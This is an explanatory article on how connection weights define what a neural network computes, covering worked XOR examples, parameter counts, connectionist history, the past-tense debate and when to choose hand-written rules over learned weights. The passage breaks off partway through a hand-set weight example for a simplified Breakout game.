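# How connection weights specify what a neural network does, and why they replace hand-written code

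## How weights determine what a network computes

A neural network is a computer program with two parts. The first is a short piece of code, written by people, that does little more than multiply and add numbers. The second is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the code uses as multipliers. A network that recognises handwritten digits and one that predicts the next word of a contract use much the same code, and they behave differently mostly because their weights differ.

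In ordinary programming, a person writes the rule that turns an input into an output. Nobody has managed to write a good rule for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. For such tasks, engineers write only the general-purpose code, and a training procedure called gradient descent finds the weights from examples. Andrej Karpathy's essay "Software 2.0" (2017) treats these weights as a new kind of program code. But an engineer can print every weight and still not know what the network will do in a given case, and there is usually no line to edit when the behaviour is wrong. Both difficulties come from how weights act on an input, and they occur even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

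### One unit

The building block is the unit, which many writers call a neuron. It takes in several numbers and puts out one. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the calculation in two steps. The unit has one weight for each of its inputs. It multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b, or in short z = w·x + b

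It then applies a fixed function to z. Perhaps the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). The whole unit is therefore

a = relu(w·x + b)

and the result, a, is the unit's activation.

A larger input raises the unit's activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. A weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. The bias sets the total that the weighted inputs must exceed before the unit's output rises above zero.

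Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. ReLU leaves this value unchanged, while the sigmoid, an older function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, would give 0.70. The third input has the largest weight but contributes least, because each contribution is the weight multiplied by the input, and this input is small. The unit's activation changes with its inputs, but its weights stay the same.

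A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so counts of a network's weights usually include the biases. The word "parameter" covers both weights and biases.

### Layers and the forward pass

A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. Each unit has its own list of weights, and stacking these lists as rows gives a table of numbers, the weight matrix W. The entry in row j and column i is the weight on the connection from input i to unit j. One line then describes the whole layer:

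h = relu(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, b the list of biases and h the list of activations. ReLU acts on each entry separately. The next layer takes h as its input. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest arrangement, signals run only from earlier layers to later ones. A layer is fully connected if each of its units receives the output of every unit in the previous layer.

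One run from input to output is a forward pass. Jurafsky and Martin write it as a loop of a few lines, because the calculation has the same form at every layer. In Python, with "@" for matrix multiplication, it looks roughly like this:

```
def forward(x, layers):
    a = x
    for W, b, g in layers:
        a = g(W @ a + b)
    return a
```

These lines contain nothing specific to digits, cats or words. People still have to choose the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, how they connect and the fixed function g that each layer applies. All the values of W and b are stored in a weight file, or checkpoint, which the code loads before running the network.

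Mathematicians write a neural network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. The architecture defines a family of functions, and the value of θ determines which one the network computes.

### Three logical functions from one piece of code

The smallest useful examples are logic functions of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is.

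A single unit can manage the first two. Take a perceptron, an early kind of unit that puts out 1 if w·x + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 1, a bias of −1 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR. No choice of numbers gives XOR, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. The reason takes four lines of algebra, one for each input:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w1 + b > 0
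- (0, 1) must give 1, so w2 + b > 0
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, hence w1 + w2 + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, −b is at least zero, so w1 + w2 + b must be positive, which contradicts the fourth line. Geometrically, a single unit divides the plane with one straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other.

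A hidden layer of two units removes the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin use a network from the textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = relu(u1·h1 + u2·h2)

All four weights into the hidden layer equal 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output bias is 0. Setting the two output weights, u1 and u2, to 1 and −2 makes the network compute XOR. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units compute relu(1 + 1) = 2 and relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the output is relu(1·2 − 2·1) = 0, as XOR requires. For (0, 1), the hidden activations are 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

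Other values of u1 and u2 turn the same network into AND or OR:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | weights (1, −2): XOR | weights (0, 1): AND | weights (1, −1): OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The code and seven of the network's nine parameters are the same in all three columns. The other two parameters determine which logical function the program computes.

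When one input is on, the hidden activations are (1, 0) and the sum reaching the output unit is u1. When both are on, the activations are (2, 1) and the sum is 2·u1 + u2. For any non-negative p and q, setting u1 = p and u2 = q − 2p therefore makes the network output p for one active input and q for two. For XOR, p = 1 and q = 0, so u1 = 1 and u2 = −2. With u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, the network would count its active inputs instead.

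The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, so the network gives them the same output whatever the output weights are. These shared activations make XOR possible, because a straight line can then separate the cases. They also prevent the network from computing "x1 but not x2" unless a weight in the hidden layer changes.

The fixed function matters as much as the numbers. Without ReLU, the XOR weights would give (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to the linear formula 2 − x1 − x2. The outputs would then be 2, 1, 1, 0 instead of 0, 1, 1, 0. They differ only at (0, 0), where the sum entering h2 is −1 and ReLU changes it to zero. Without a function like ReLU between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

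A network's weights and architecture together determine its function, but different weights can produce the same function. Jurafsky and Martin note that infinitely many sets of weights would implement AND or OR equally well. In the XOR network, multiplying the weights and bias going into h2 by ten and changing its output weight from −2 to −0.2 would leave every output the same.

### What a single weight means

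A programmer would write XOR in one line, such as `return 1 if x1 != x2 else 0`, and could turn it into a test for equality by changing `!=` to `==`. No single part of the network contains the test for inequality. The weight of −2 cancels the contribution of h1 when both inputs are on, and it is the right amount only because h1 is then 2 and h2 is 1. The same unit h2 supplies the whole answer in the AND network, but in the XOR network it only corrects the contribution of h1.

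Most weights also affect the outputs for several inputs. In the XOR network, the weight from h1 to the output contributes to three of the four rows of the table. Raising it from 1 to 2 changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 2, 2, 2, so an attempt to adjust one answer alters three. For the input (0, 0), however, both hidden activations are zero, so the output weights have no effect on the result. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this holds for large networks too: when ReLU sets a unit to zero, the weights leading into and out of that unit have no further effect on the output for that input. Different weights therefore matter for different inputs. Even so, the parameters form one long list with no obvious division into parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues devote most of their work to finding such a division.

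Small changes to weights tend to have small effects, which is seldom true of changes to program text. If the −2 in the XOR network drifts to −1.9, the answer for (1, 1) becomes 0.1 instead of 0, which is slightly wrong but still usable. Deleting a character from a line of Python is more likely to stop the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* lists this graceful degradation among the strengths of networks and contrasts it with the catastrophic failures typical of damaged conventional computers. Gradient descent depends on the same smoothness because it improves a network through many small adjustments.

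Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the weights of a trained network to the compiled instructions of a program whose source code is missing. The units correspond roughly to the program's registers or variables. They remark that a researcher can observe every weight and activation but has difficulty finding out what the values represent. A weight of 0.7 between two hidden units is uninformative until the researcher knows what activates each unit. In one of their examples, the incoming weights of a car-detecting unit in an image classifier make sense once the researcher knows which earlier units respond to windows and which to wheels. The weights then describe a pattern of windows above wheels. If the same weights connected other units, they would describe a different pattern or none at all.

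A compiled instruction does one definite thing each time it runs, and the compiler put it there for a reason, but it is less clear whether every large weight in a network is there for a reason. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in the online interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread, examines this question in a language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers followed how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the last fragment to predict is "E". Each candidate's score is the sum of contributions from three routes through the network. None of the routes gives "E" its highest score, since one favours "Mrs", another "ely" and the third "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only candidate that scores fairly well on all three. The researchers also multiplied together the stored weights along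 each route to get the net effect of one element on another. Along the most direct route, the largest effect of the fragment "IN" on the output was to favour "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A typical combined weight of this sort improved predictions at some points in the text and worsened them at others.

A weight applies whenever its sending unit is active, whether or not it helps in that case, and the answer comes from the sum of all the contributions. Unlike a condition in a program, then, a weight can't be judged right or wrong by itself, only together with the other weights that contribute to the same sum.

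### Counting weights

A network's architecture determines its number of parameters. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m units has n × m weights and m biases. A small classifier for handwritten digits might take a 28 by 28 pixel image as 784 inputs and pass it through two hidden layers of 32 units each to 10 output units, one for each digit.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
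| 784 inputs to 32 units | 25,088 | 32 | 25,120 |
| 32 units to 32 units | 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| 32 units to 10 units | 320 | 10 | 330 |
| Whole network | 26,432 | 74 | 26,506 |

About 95 per cent of the parameters are in the first layer, because a picture has many pixels. Even this toy network has too many parameters for a person to take in one at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It is a transformer, the usual architecture for language, with four layers and a width of 768, meaning that 768 numbers represent each position in the text as it moves from layer to layer. Each layer has four 768 by 768 matrices for attention, the operation that carries information from one position to another, and two 768 by 3,072 matrices for an ordinary hidden layer. That is about 7.1 million weights per layer and 28 million for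 all four. Another 38.6 million weights are in a table with one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,277 words and word fragments in the vocabulary, bringing the total to about 67 million. The network uses this table both to turn words into numbers at the start and to score the possible next words at the end.

Attention mixes information from different positions in proportions that engineers often call "attention weights". The network recalculates these proportions for every text, so despite the name they are activations and are not stored in the weight file.

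AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was of similar size. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, and they trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its layers are far larger than the digit classifier's, but it has only about 90 parameters per unit, compared with roughly 360, because five of its layers are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different places share one set of weights, so a single stored number scales the signal on many connections. Language models similarly apply the same matrices at every position in a text.

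The largest published weight files are now tens of thousands of times bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and the Beijing company put the full weights online for anyone to download on 27 July 2026. According to the model card, Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and only 104 billion of its parameters, under 4 per cent, are active at a time. It is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, and a routing step selects a few of them for each word or fragment (16 out of 896, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). This step is the nearest thing in a large network to a branch in a program, where a condition determines which instructions run. But the routing depends on learned weights too, so there is no written condition to look up.

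| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| XOR network | 9 |
| Digit classifier | 26,506 |
| AlexNet (2012) | about 60 million |
| Language model of Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | about 67 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion |

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a pattern of connections can do what a program does is older than most programming languages. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated nerve cells as elements that either fire or do not, and showed that propositional logic can describe what a net of them does. They also showed that, conversely, for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. The XOR network above follows their approach, in that a person works out the connections by reasoning about the function.

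Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, opened *The Perceptron* (1958) by asking in what form the brain stores information and how the stored information influences recognition and behaviour. His perceptron stored information in its connections and came with a rule for adjusting them. According to Thomas and McClelland's *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, this rule would find suitable weights for any function that a network without hidden units can compute, but Minsky and Papert then showed how limited that set of functions is. Researchers could describe more powerful networks with hidden units, such as the one in the XOR example, but they had no procedure for finding the weights.

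Backpropagation, which works out how a change in each weight would affect the error, filled the gap. Several people discovered it independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how useful it was. The same year, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which set out a general framework for such models. The framework includes units, activations and rules for passing activations on, but learning can change only the strengths of the connections. Knowledge gained from experience therefore has to be stored in those strengths, and Thomas and McClelland say this is why the approach is called connectionism.

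Smolensky (1988) argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the function a network computes depends on its connection strengths, which researchers usually regard as encoding the system's knowledge. He wrote that the strengths in that sense "play the role of the program in a conventional computer", and added that many networks program themselves.

Connectionists disagreed about whether a network's weights implement symbolic rules. Some held that a network runs a symbolic program much as a laptop's transistors do, so somebody who understood the weights well enough could recover the rules. Others thought there were no such rules to recover. Smolensky took a middle position. He expected a network's behaviour to appear to follow rules in broad outline but depart from them in detail, because it comes from balancing many numerical influences. The XOR network is a small example. It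 follows the rule exactly when its inputs are zeros and ones, but given 0.6 and 0.6, which the rule doesn't cover, it computes hidden activations of 1.2 and 0.2 and outputs 0.8.

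## Deciding whether to write rules or learn weights

People can do many things whose rules they can't state. Anyone who reads can tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, and a bilingual reader notices a clumsy translation at once, but neither could write down the test they apply. A rule for the digit 7 might require a horizontal stroke at the top and a slanting one below it. But some people draw a bar through the middle of a 7, and others write a 1 with a flag that looks like a short horizontal stroke. The program also receives only the brightness of each pixel, not strokes, and many of these values change when the writer shifts the digit slightly to the left.

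Rules run into exceptions even in tidier material. Some English verbs, such as "hit", "cut", "shut", "hurt" and "burst", stay the same in the past tense. They are all short and end in t or d, so a programmer might propose that such verbs don't change. But "jut", "strut", "spurt" and "bust" all take -ed. Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, collected these examples and concluded that the unchanging verbs share a sound pattern, but that the pattern doesn't determine which verbs belong to the group. A programmer can add conditions to exclude each counterexample, but the rule then gradually becomes a list of individual verbs.

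### The argument for learned programs

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, made the general case for learned weights in *Software 2.0*. He describes writing code as picking out one program from the space of all possible programs. The designers of a neural network instead choose an architecture, which picks out a region of that space, and set a goal, such as matching labelled examples or winning at Go. Training then searches the region for a program that meets the goal. The dataset and architecture serve as the source code, training as the compiler, and the weights as the compiled binary. When the program fails on a rare case, engineers add labelled examples of that case and retrain instead of editing the logic.

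Karpathy wrote that, for a large share of practical problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is much easier than writing the program. He predicted that networks would take over wherever people find the algorithm hard to design but can check its results easily and repeatedly. He also listed engineering advantages. A forward pass repeats the same few operations, so it suits simple specialised chips, and it normally takes the same time and memory whatever the input. An engineer who needs a faster program can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it and accept slightly worse results. It would be far harder to trade quality for speed in this way with a large C++ program.

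Karpathy acknowledged that in many applications people will have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one they don't. Networks can also fail without anyone noticing, for instance by picking up a bias in the training data.

The comparison with a compiler is imperfect because a dataset specifies outputs only for the inputs it contains, whereas a compiled program has to behave as its source code specifies on every input. For instance, the four rows of the XOR table don't specify an output for the inputs 0.6 and 0.6.

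In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Tomas Petricek (2020) used an idea from the physicist Percy Bridgman to ask whether a trained network is a different kind of program. Bridgman held that a concept means no more than the operations people use to work with it. For temperature, one such operation is reading a mercury thermometer, which stops working at 356.7 °C, when mercury boils. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured hotter kilns by how much small clay cylinders shrank. In Bridgman's view, these were two concepts of temperature. When Wedgwood tried to convert one scale into the other, he put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F instead of 1,763 °F.

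Petricek applied the same test to programs. Running a network hardly differs from running any other program, since both are long sequences of instructions, but the other operations differ more. Programmers write the logic of an ordinary program, while training adjusts a network's numbers to fit data. People can understand an ordinary program by studying the code or asking whoever wrote it, and they can try to prove that it meets its specification. They can also prove that a network's code multiplies and adds correctly, but that reveals little about whether the network recognises cats.

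Large conventional programs are also hard to understand, and Petricek gives the example of the simulations that physicists use at CERN. But a programmer chose each line and constant in them, so somebody knows, or once knew, the reason for it. Explaining a single weight would require going back through the entire training process. Each added layer also multiplies the number of routes through a network. Even the small digit classifier has about 8 million routes from its pixels to its outputs, and a third hidden layer of 32 units would raise that to 257 million. The choice between rules and weights therefore affects how hard a program is to understand, check and correct at least as much as how hard it is to produce.

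### The past-tense dispute

Cognitive scientists argued over rules and weights thirty years before Karpathy's essay, using the English past tense as their test case. They wanted to know how people store their knowledge of language, but the dispute is also useful to engineers because both sides examined one small task, one network and a full list of the network's mistakes.

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 do something else. Children first use the past tense of a few common verbs correctly, including irregular forms such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" and "goed", and they can form the past tense of an invented verb such as "rick". The correct irregular forms then gradually return. Many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that the child has acquired a rule, since nobody could have learned "goed" by imitation.

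Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, tried to reproduce the stages in which children learn the past tense, using a network that contained no stated rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe the honeycomb, but the process that produces it contains no statement of the rule.

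Rumelhart and McClelland first had to turn words, which vary in length, into a list of numbers of fixed length. One option was to describe each word by its overlapping triples of sounds, so that "came" would consist of start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and connecting an input unit for each triple to an output unit for each would take nearly two billion weights. They therefore used 460 coarser features, each covering many similar triples. One stands for any vowel between two consonants of a broad class that includes k and m. The network had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, with every input connected to every output and no hidden layer. Its 211,600 weights all started at zero. Whenever an output unit was wrong, Rosenblatt's learning rule raised or lowered the weights to it from the active inputs by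 one.

A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. The inputs form three groups (units 1 to 3, units 4 to 6, and the pair 7 and 8), and every pattern activates a single unit in each group. The rule keeps the first two active units and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. After training on such pairs, the weight from each of the first six inputs to the output with the same number was about 60. The weights from each of those inputs to the other two outputs in its group were around −37, and the weights that swapped 7 and 8 were about 50 in size.

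Rumelhart and McClelland then made 1-4-7 an exception that should stay 1-4-7. They trained a fresh network on this exception and one regular pair until it was close to 90 per cent accurate on each output unit. When they brought in all 18 patterns, 17 of them regular, the network began to produce the regular output for the exception too. It took hundreds more rounds to get the exception right nearly every time, mainly through strong positive weights from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7. Suppose, in round numbers, that the weight from input 7 to output 7 is −50 and those from inputs 1 and 4 are 40 each. For 1-4-7 the sum is 40 + 40 − 50 = 30, so output 7 comes on. For the regular pattern 1-5-7, with a weight of zero from input 5, the sum is 40 − 50 = −10 and output 7 stays off, so the exception depends on both positive weights together.

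The full network went through the same stages. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more verbs, mostly regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For roughly the first 20 of those 190 rounds, regularised forms of the common irregular verbs scored higher than the correct ones. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

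They also tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got over 90 per cent of the output features right, and its responses to "weep" and "cling" included "wept" and "clung" alongside the regular forms. Of the 72 regular verbs in the test, the correct form was the only strong response for 48 and one of several strong responses for another 12. Six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", produced no strong response at all. The network produced "membled" for "mail", and one of its responses for "tour" was "toureder".

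Pinker and Prince judged the same results a failure. By their count, the network got 24 of the 72 regular verbs wrong, and 20 of those errors were unlike any they would expect from a person. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children aren't perfect either, since in one experiment they gave the regular past of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that every adult knows the past tense of "soak". By the time of the test, the network had trained on 336 regular verbs at least 190 times each.

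Their deeper objections concerned the architecture. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any stem, whatever its sounds. Marcus (2003) describes such rules as relations between variables, like equations in algebra. The network had no variable that could stand for "any stem". Each weight linked one sound feature to another, so a verb with unfamiliar features might get no clear answer. The input code also made some correct answers impossible. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung", and a network that receives only the sounds can't learn to treat them differently.

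Pinker and Prince also showed that the childlike mistakes were weak evidence for networks, because a program made entirely of rules can go through a stage of making them too. They sketched a simple program that proposes rules and counts the examples supporting each one. "Speak" and "spoke" give it a narrow rule about changing the vowel between p and k. Verbs like "walk" and "pace" support a shared rule, "add t after a voiceless consonant". The program scores a rule by multiplying how well it fits the verb by its strength, which is the number of examples supporting it. With two regular examples, "spoke" scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With four, "speaked" scores 0.8, and the program switches to it.

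Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the task with an encoder-decoder network. One part of the network reads a word symbol by symbol and another part writes the answer the same way, so the triples are no longer necessary. Kirov and Cotterell found that such networks overcome most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without any simplification of the task.

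A network that performs well may still not generalise as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared five network designs on Spanish verbs such as "poner", which has an irregular stem in "pongo" and throughout the present subjunctive. The networks could learn the pattern, but none extended it to new verbs as Spanish speakers do. An earlier study of the same pattern, *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), found that networks apply it more widely than people do. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that large language models' success with invented words depends more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, presumably because larger communities write more of the text used in training.

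Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, although many areas of language research had by then absorbed the network's core ideas. An engineer who only needs correct past tenses has an easier decision, because a short program will do:

```
def past_tense(verb):
    if verb in IRREGULAR:            # about 180 entries
        return IRREGULAR[verb]
    if last_sound(verb) in ("t", "d"):
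        return verb + "id"           # wait -> waited
    if last_sound(verb) in VOICELESS:
        return verb + "t"            # walk -> walked
    return verb + "d"                # move -> moved
```

Given the sounds of each word and an entry for each irregular verb, the program handles "jump", "soak" and any regular verb that English acquires in future. Its one disadvantage compared with the network is that it can't guess "wept" if somebody forgot to list "weep", but adding the missing entry takes seconds and changes no other answer. Code works here because the task has a default rule and a short list of exceptions, whereas recognising a cat in a photograph has neither.

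### What networks have replaced

Image recognition provides the clearest measured comparison between hand-designed and learned features. Before 2012, leading systems relied on features that people had designed, such as SIFT, which describes the directions of edges around selected points in a picture. These systems learned only the final step, from features to categories, whereas AlexNet learned the features as well. On the 2010 edition of the ImageNet test, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 37.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 45.7 per cent for the best published system built on SIFT. In the 2012 competition, the right category was missing from the five best guesses of a version of AlexNet for 15.3 per cent of pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

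Karpathy's essay lists similar changes in other fields. Speech recognition went from a series of separately designed statistical stages to almost entirely neural networks, and machine translation was moving the same way. In Go, AlphaGo Zero, a network that takes the board position as input and outputs a move, had become far stronger than any hand-coded program. Most of these older systems weren't purely hand-written rules. Phrase-based translation, for example, already took its statistics from data. Networks replaced the parts that people still designed, such as the features and the division into stages.

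Learned weights can be worth using for speed alone, even when the rule is known. One of Karpathy's examples comes from databases, where programmers find records with a B-tree, a data structure that is exact and has been in use for decades. A neural network doing the same job was up to 70 per cent faster than well-optimised B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory.

### Turning a description into weights

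Gathering examples and training a separate network for every small task is too much work when a programmer might want to use the function the same afternoon. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this work for "fuzzy functions", such as picking out the important lines in a log, repairing badly formed data files or ranking search results by what the user meant. The programmer describes the function in ordinary English, and a network produces the weights for it.

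The system consists of a compiler, a language model with 4 billion parameters that reads the description, and an interpreter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose own weights never change. For each description, the compiler writes a cleaned-up version of the task with some examples, which the interpreter reads as text, and produces an adapter, a compact set of numbers applied on top of the interpreter's weights for this one function. To make the adapter, the system averages some of the compiler's internal activations into a single list of numbers, and a small network computes from that list how to mix a shared set of ready-made weight changes. Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples, so a new function needs no training of its own. Compiling one takes 2.33 seconds on their server, and the function then runs on a laptop without an internet connection.

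They compared the system with several alternatives on their own test set, FuzzyBench. In the table, "prompted" means a model received the description directly, without an adapter.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6-billion model (Qwen3), prompted | 9.84% |
| Python code written by a language model | 35.81% |
| 0.6-billion model, fine-tuned once for all functions | 58.40% |
| 32-billion model (Qwen3), prompted | 68.70% |
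| Program-as-Weights with the 0.6-billion model | 73.78% |
| 20-billion model (gpt-oss), prompted | 85.45% |

A small model with the right adapter did better than a prompted model from the same family with over fifty times as many parameters. Fine-tuning the small model once for all functions scored 15 points lower than giving each function its own weights. However, the comparison with the 32-billion-parameter model makes the small model look somewhat better than it is, because gpt-oss beat both by a wide margin. FuzzyBench also resembles the compiler's training data, and its test answers are ones on which two strong language models agreed. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, the small model lost its advantage, with 50.68 per cent correct against 51.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

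With Program-as-Weights, the programmer writes down what the function should do, as in ordinary programming, but can leave terms like "important" undefined. To correct a function, the programmer can start by rewriting its description. But the result is still a set of weights that nobody can read, and each adapter takes up 23 megabytes, while the Python programs in the comparison averaged less than 0.1 kilobytes.

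### The case for code

Python scored low in that comparison on tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose because they resist rules. On a different test, detecting spam in text messages, Python code written by a language model scored 86.41 per cent and Program-as-Weights scored 80.77. Spam tends to repeat words and phrases, which may be why simple rules do well. In three other labelling tests, Program-as-Weights scored between 90 and 96 per cent and the Python code between 50 and 74. Tasks that sound fuzzy thus differ in how well rules handle them, and trying a few rules first takes little effort.

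When someone can state the rule, code can apply it exactly. A function that adds two prices gives the right total for every pair the machine can represent, including pairs no one has tried. A network trained on examples of addition might be right almost every time, but its designers would have to estimate its accuracy from tests, which can't cover every case.

People can also read code. A customer who disputes a bill can ask which rule produced it, and an auditor can follow the calculation line by line. When a rule is wrong or a law changes, a programmer edits the relevant line, and in a well-organised program the change affects little else. Changing one of a network's answers means changing weights that also affect many of its other answers. Karpathy's remedy of adding more examples works, but somebody has to collect and label them, retrain the network and check that the old answers are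 still right.

When Karpathy wrote in 2017, people had to write nearly all code themselves. Language models can now write it in seconds from a description, so writing rules instead of collecting data takes much less work. The models can't supply a rule that doesn't exist, as the 35.81 per cent figure shows. But when a rule exists and is just long or tedious to write out, that labour is no longer much reason to prefer a network. A programmer can consult a language model once, while writing the program, and keep code that people can read and that gives the same answer every time.

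### Questions to ask of a task

In most cases, four questions are enough to decide between writing rules and learning weights. Can anyone state the rule? Are there examples of correct answers, or an easy way to check answers? How serious is a mistake, and will anyone notice it? Does the answer have to be exact? Nearly all the answers for calculating the sales tax on an invoice are the opposite of those for deciding whether an email needs immediate attention, a sample function used by Zhang and colleagues.

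| Question | Sales tax on an invoice | Urgency of an email |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone state the rule? | Yes, the law does | Only roughly |
| Are there examples? | Plenty, but the rule makes them unnecessary | Yes, in past emails and how people handled them |
| What does a mistake cost? | Money and possibly a penalty, repeated on every similar invoice | Usually a short delay or an unnecessary interruption |
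| Must the answer be exact? | Yes, to the penny | No, and two careful people may disagree |

Hand-written code is the better choice for calculating sales tax. If the rate changes from 20 to 21 per cent, a programmer changes one number, whereas a network would need new examples and might still give the old answer for some invoices. Learned weights are better suited to identifying urgent email, because urgency depends on wording, context and who is writing. "Can we talk tomorrow?" may be urgent from a colleague who is about to resign but not from a salesman, so any list of keywords would soon fail.

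The decision can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the inbox belongs to a hospital ward, a missed message could harm a patient, so a level of accuracy that suits an office would be too low. The ward could still use a network alongside hand-written code. A rule could send every message from the emergency department straight to a nurse, and the network would sort only the rest.

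## Setting the weights by hand or with a compiler

A forward pass runs the same way wherever the weights came from. They usually come from training, but a person who knows what a network should compute can work out the weights by hand, as in the XOR network. This also works for larger tasks, as long as there is a program to translate into weights.

### From a strategy to a weight file

In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling ball. The board has ten columns, numbered 0 to 9. The ball is in column x, has h rows left to fall and moves one column to the right for each row it falls. The paddle is in column p, and the network has to choose whether to move it right, move it left or leave it in place.

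A sensible strategy is to work out where the ball will land and move towards that column. Without a wall, a ball in column x with h rows to fall would land in column u = x + h. If u is greater than 9, the ball bounces off the right-hand wall and comes back by as many columns as it would have overshot, so it lands in column u − 2·relu(u − 9). For example, a ball in column 7 with five rows to fall would overshoot column 9 by three, so it lands in column 12 − 6 = 6. A single unit with a bias of −9 can compute relu(u − 9), which is the overshoot if the ball bounces and zero if it doesn't.

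The network also needs switches, because the paddle should make the same move whether the ball will land one column away or eight. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) give a formula for building a switch from two ReLU units when the sum z is a whole number:

switch(z ≥ θ) = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

When z is a whole number below the threshold θ, both units output 0. When z is a whole number at or above θ, the first unit's output is 1 larger than the second's, so the difference is 1. If z can also take fractional values, the difference climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, and making the weights a thousand times larger shrinks that interval to a thousandth of its length. Large weights also make a sigmoid unit switch sharply, which is why they are common in hand-set networks.

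The rest is a matter of filling in the tables:

```
# inputs: ball column x, rows left to fall h, paddle column p
W1 = [[1, 1, 0],        # u, the landing column without a wall
      [1, 1, 0],        # overshoot beyond column 9
      [0, 0, 1]]        # paddle column
b1 = [0, -9, 0]

# d = landing column minus paddle column
W2 = [[ 1, -2, -1],     # relu(d)
      [ 1, -2, -1],     # relu(d - 1)
      [-1,  2,  1],     # relu(-d)
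      [-1,  2,  1]]     # relu(-d - 1)
b2 = [0, -1, 0, -1]

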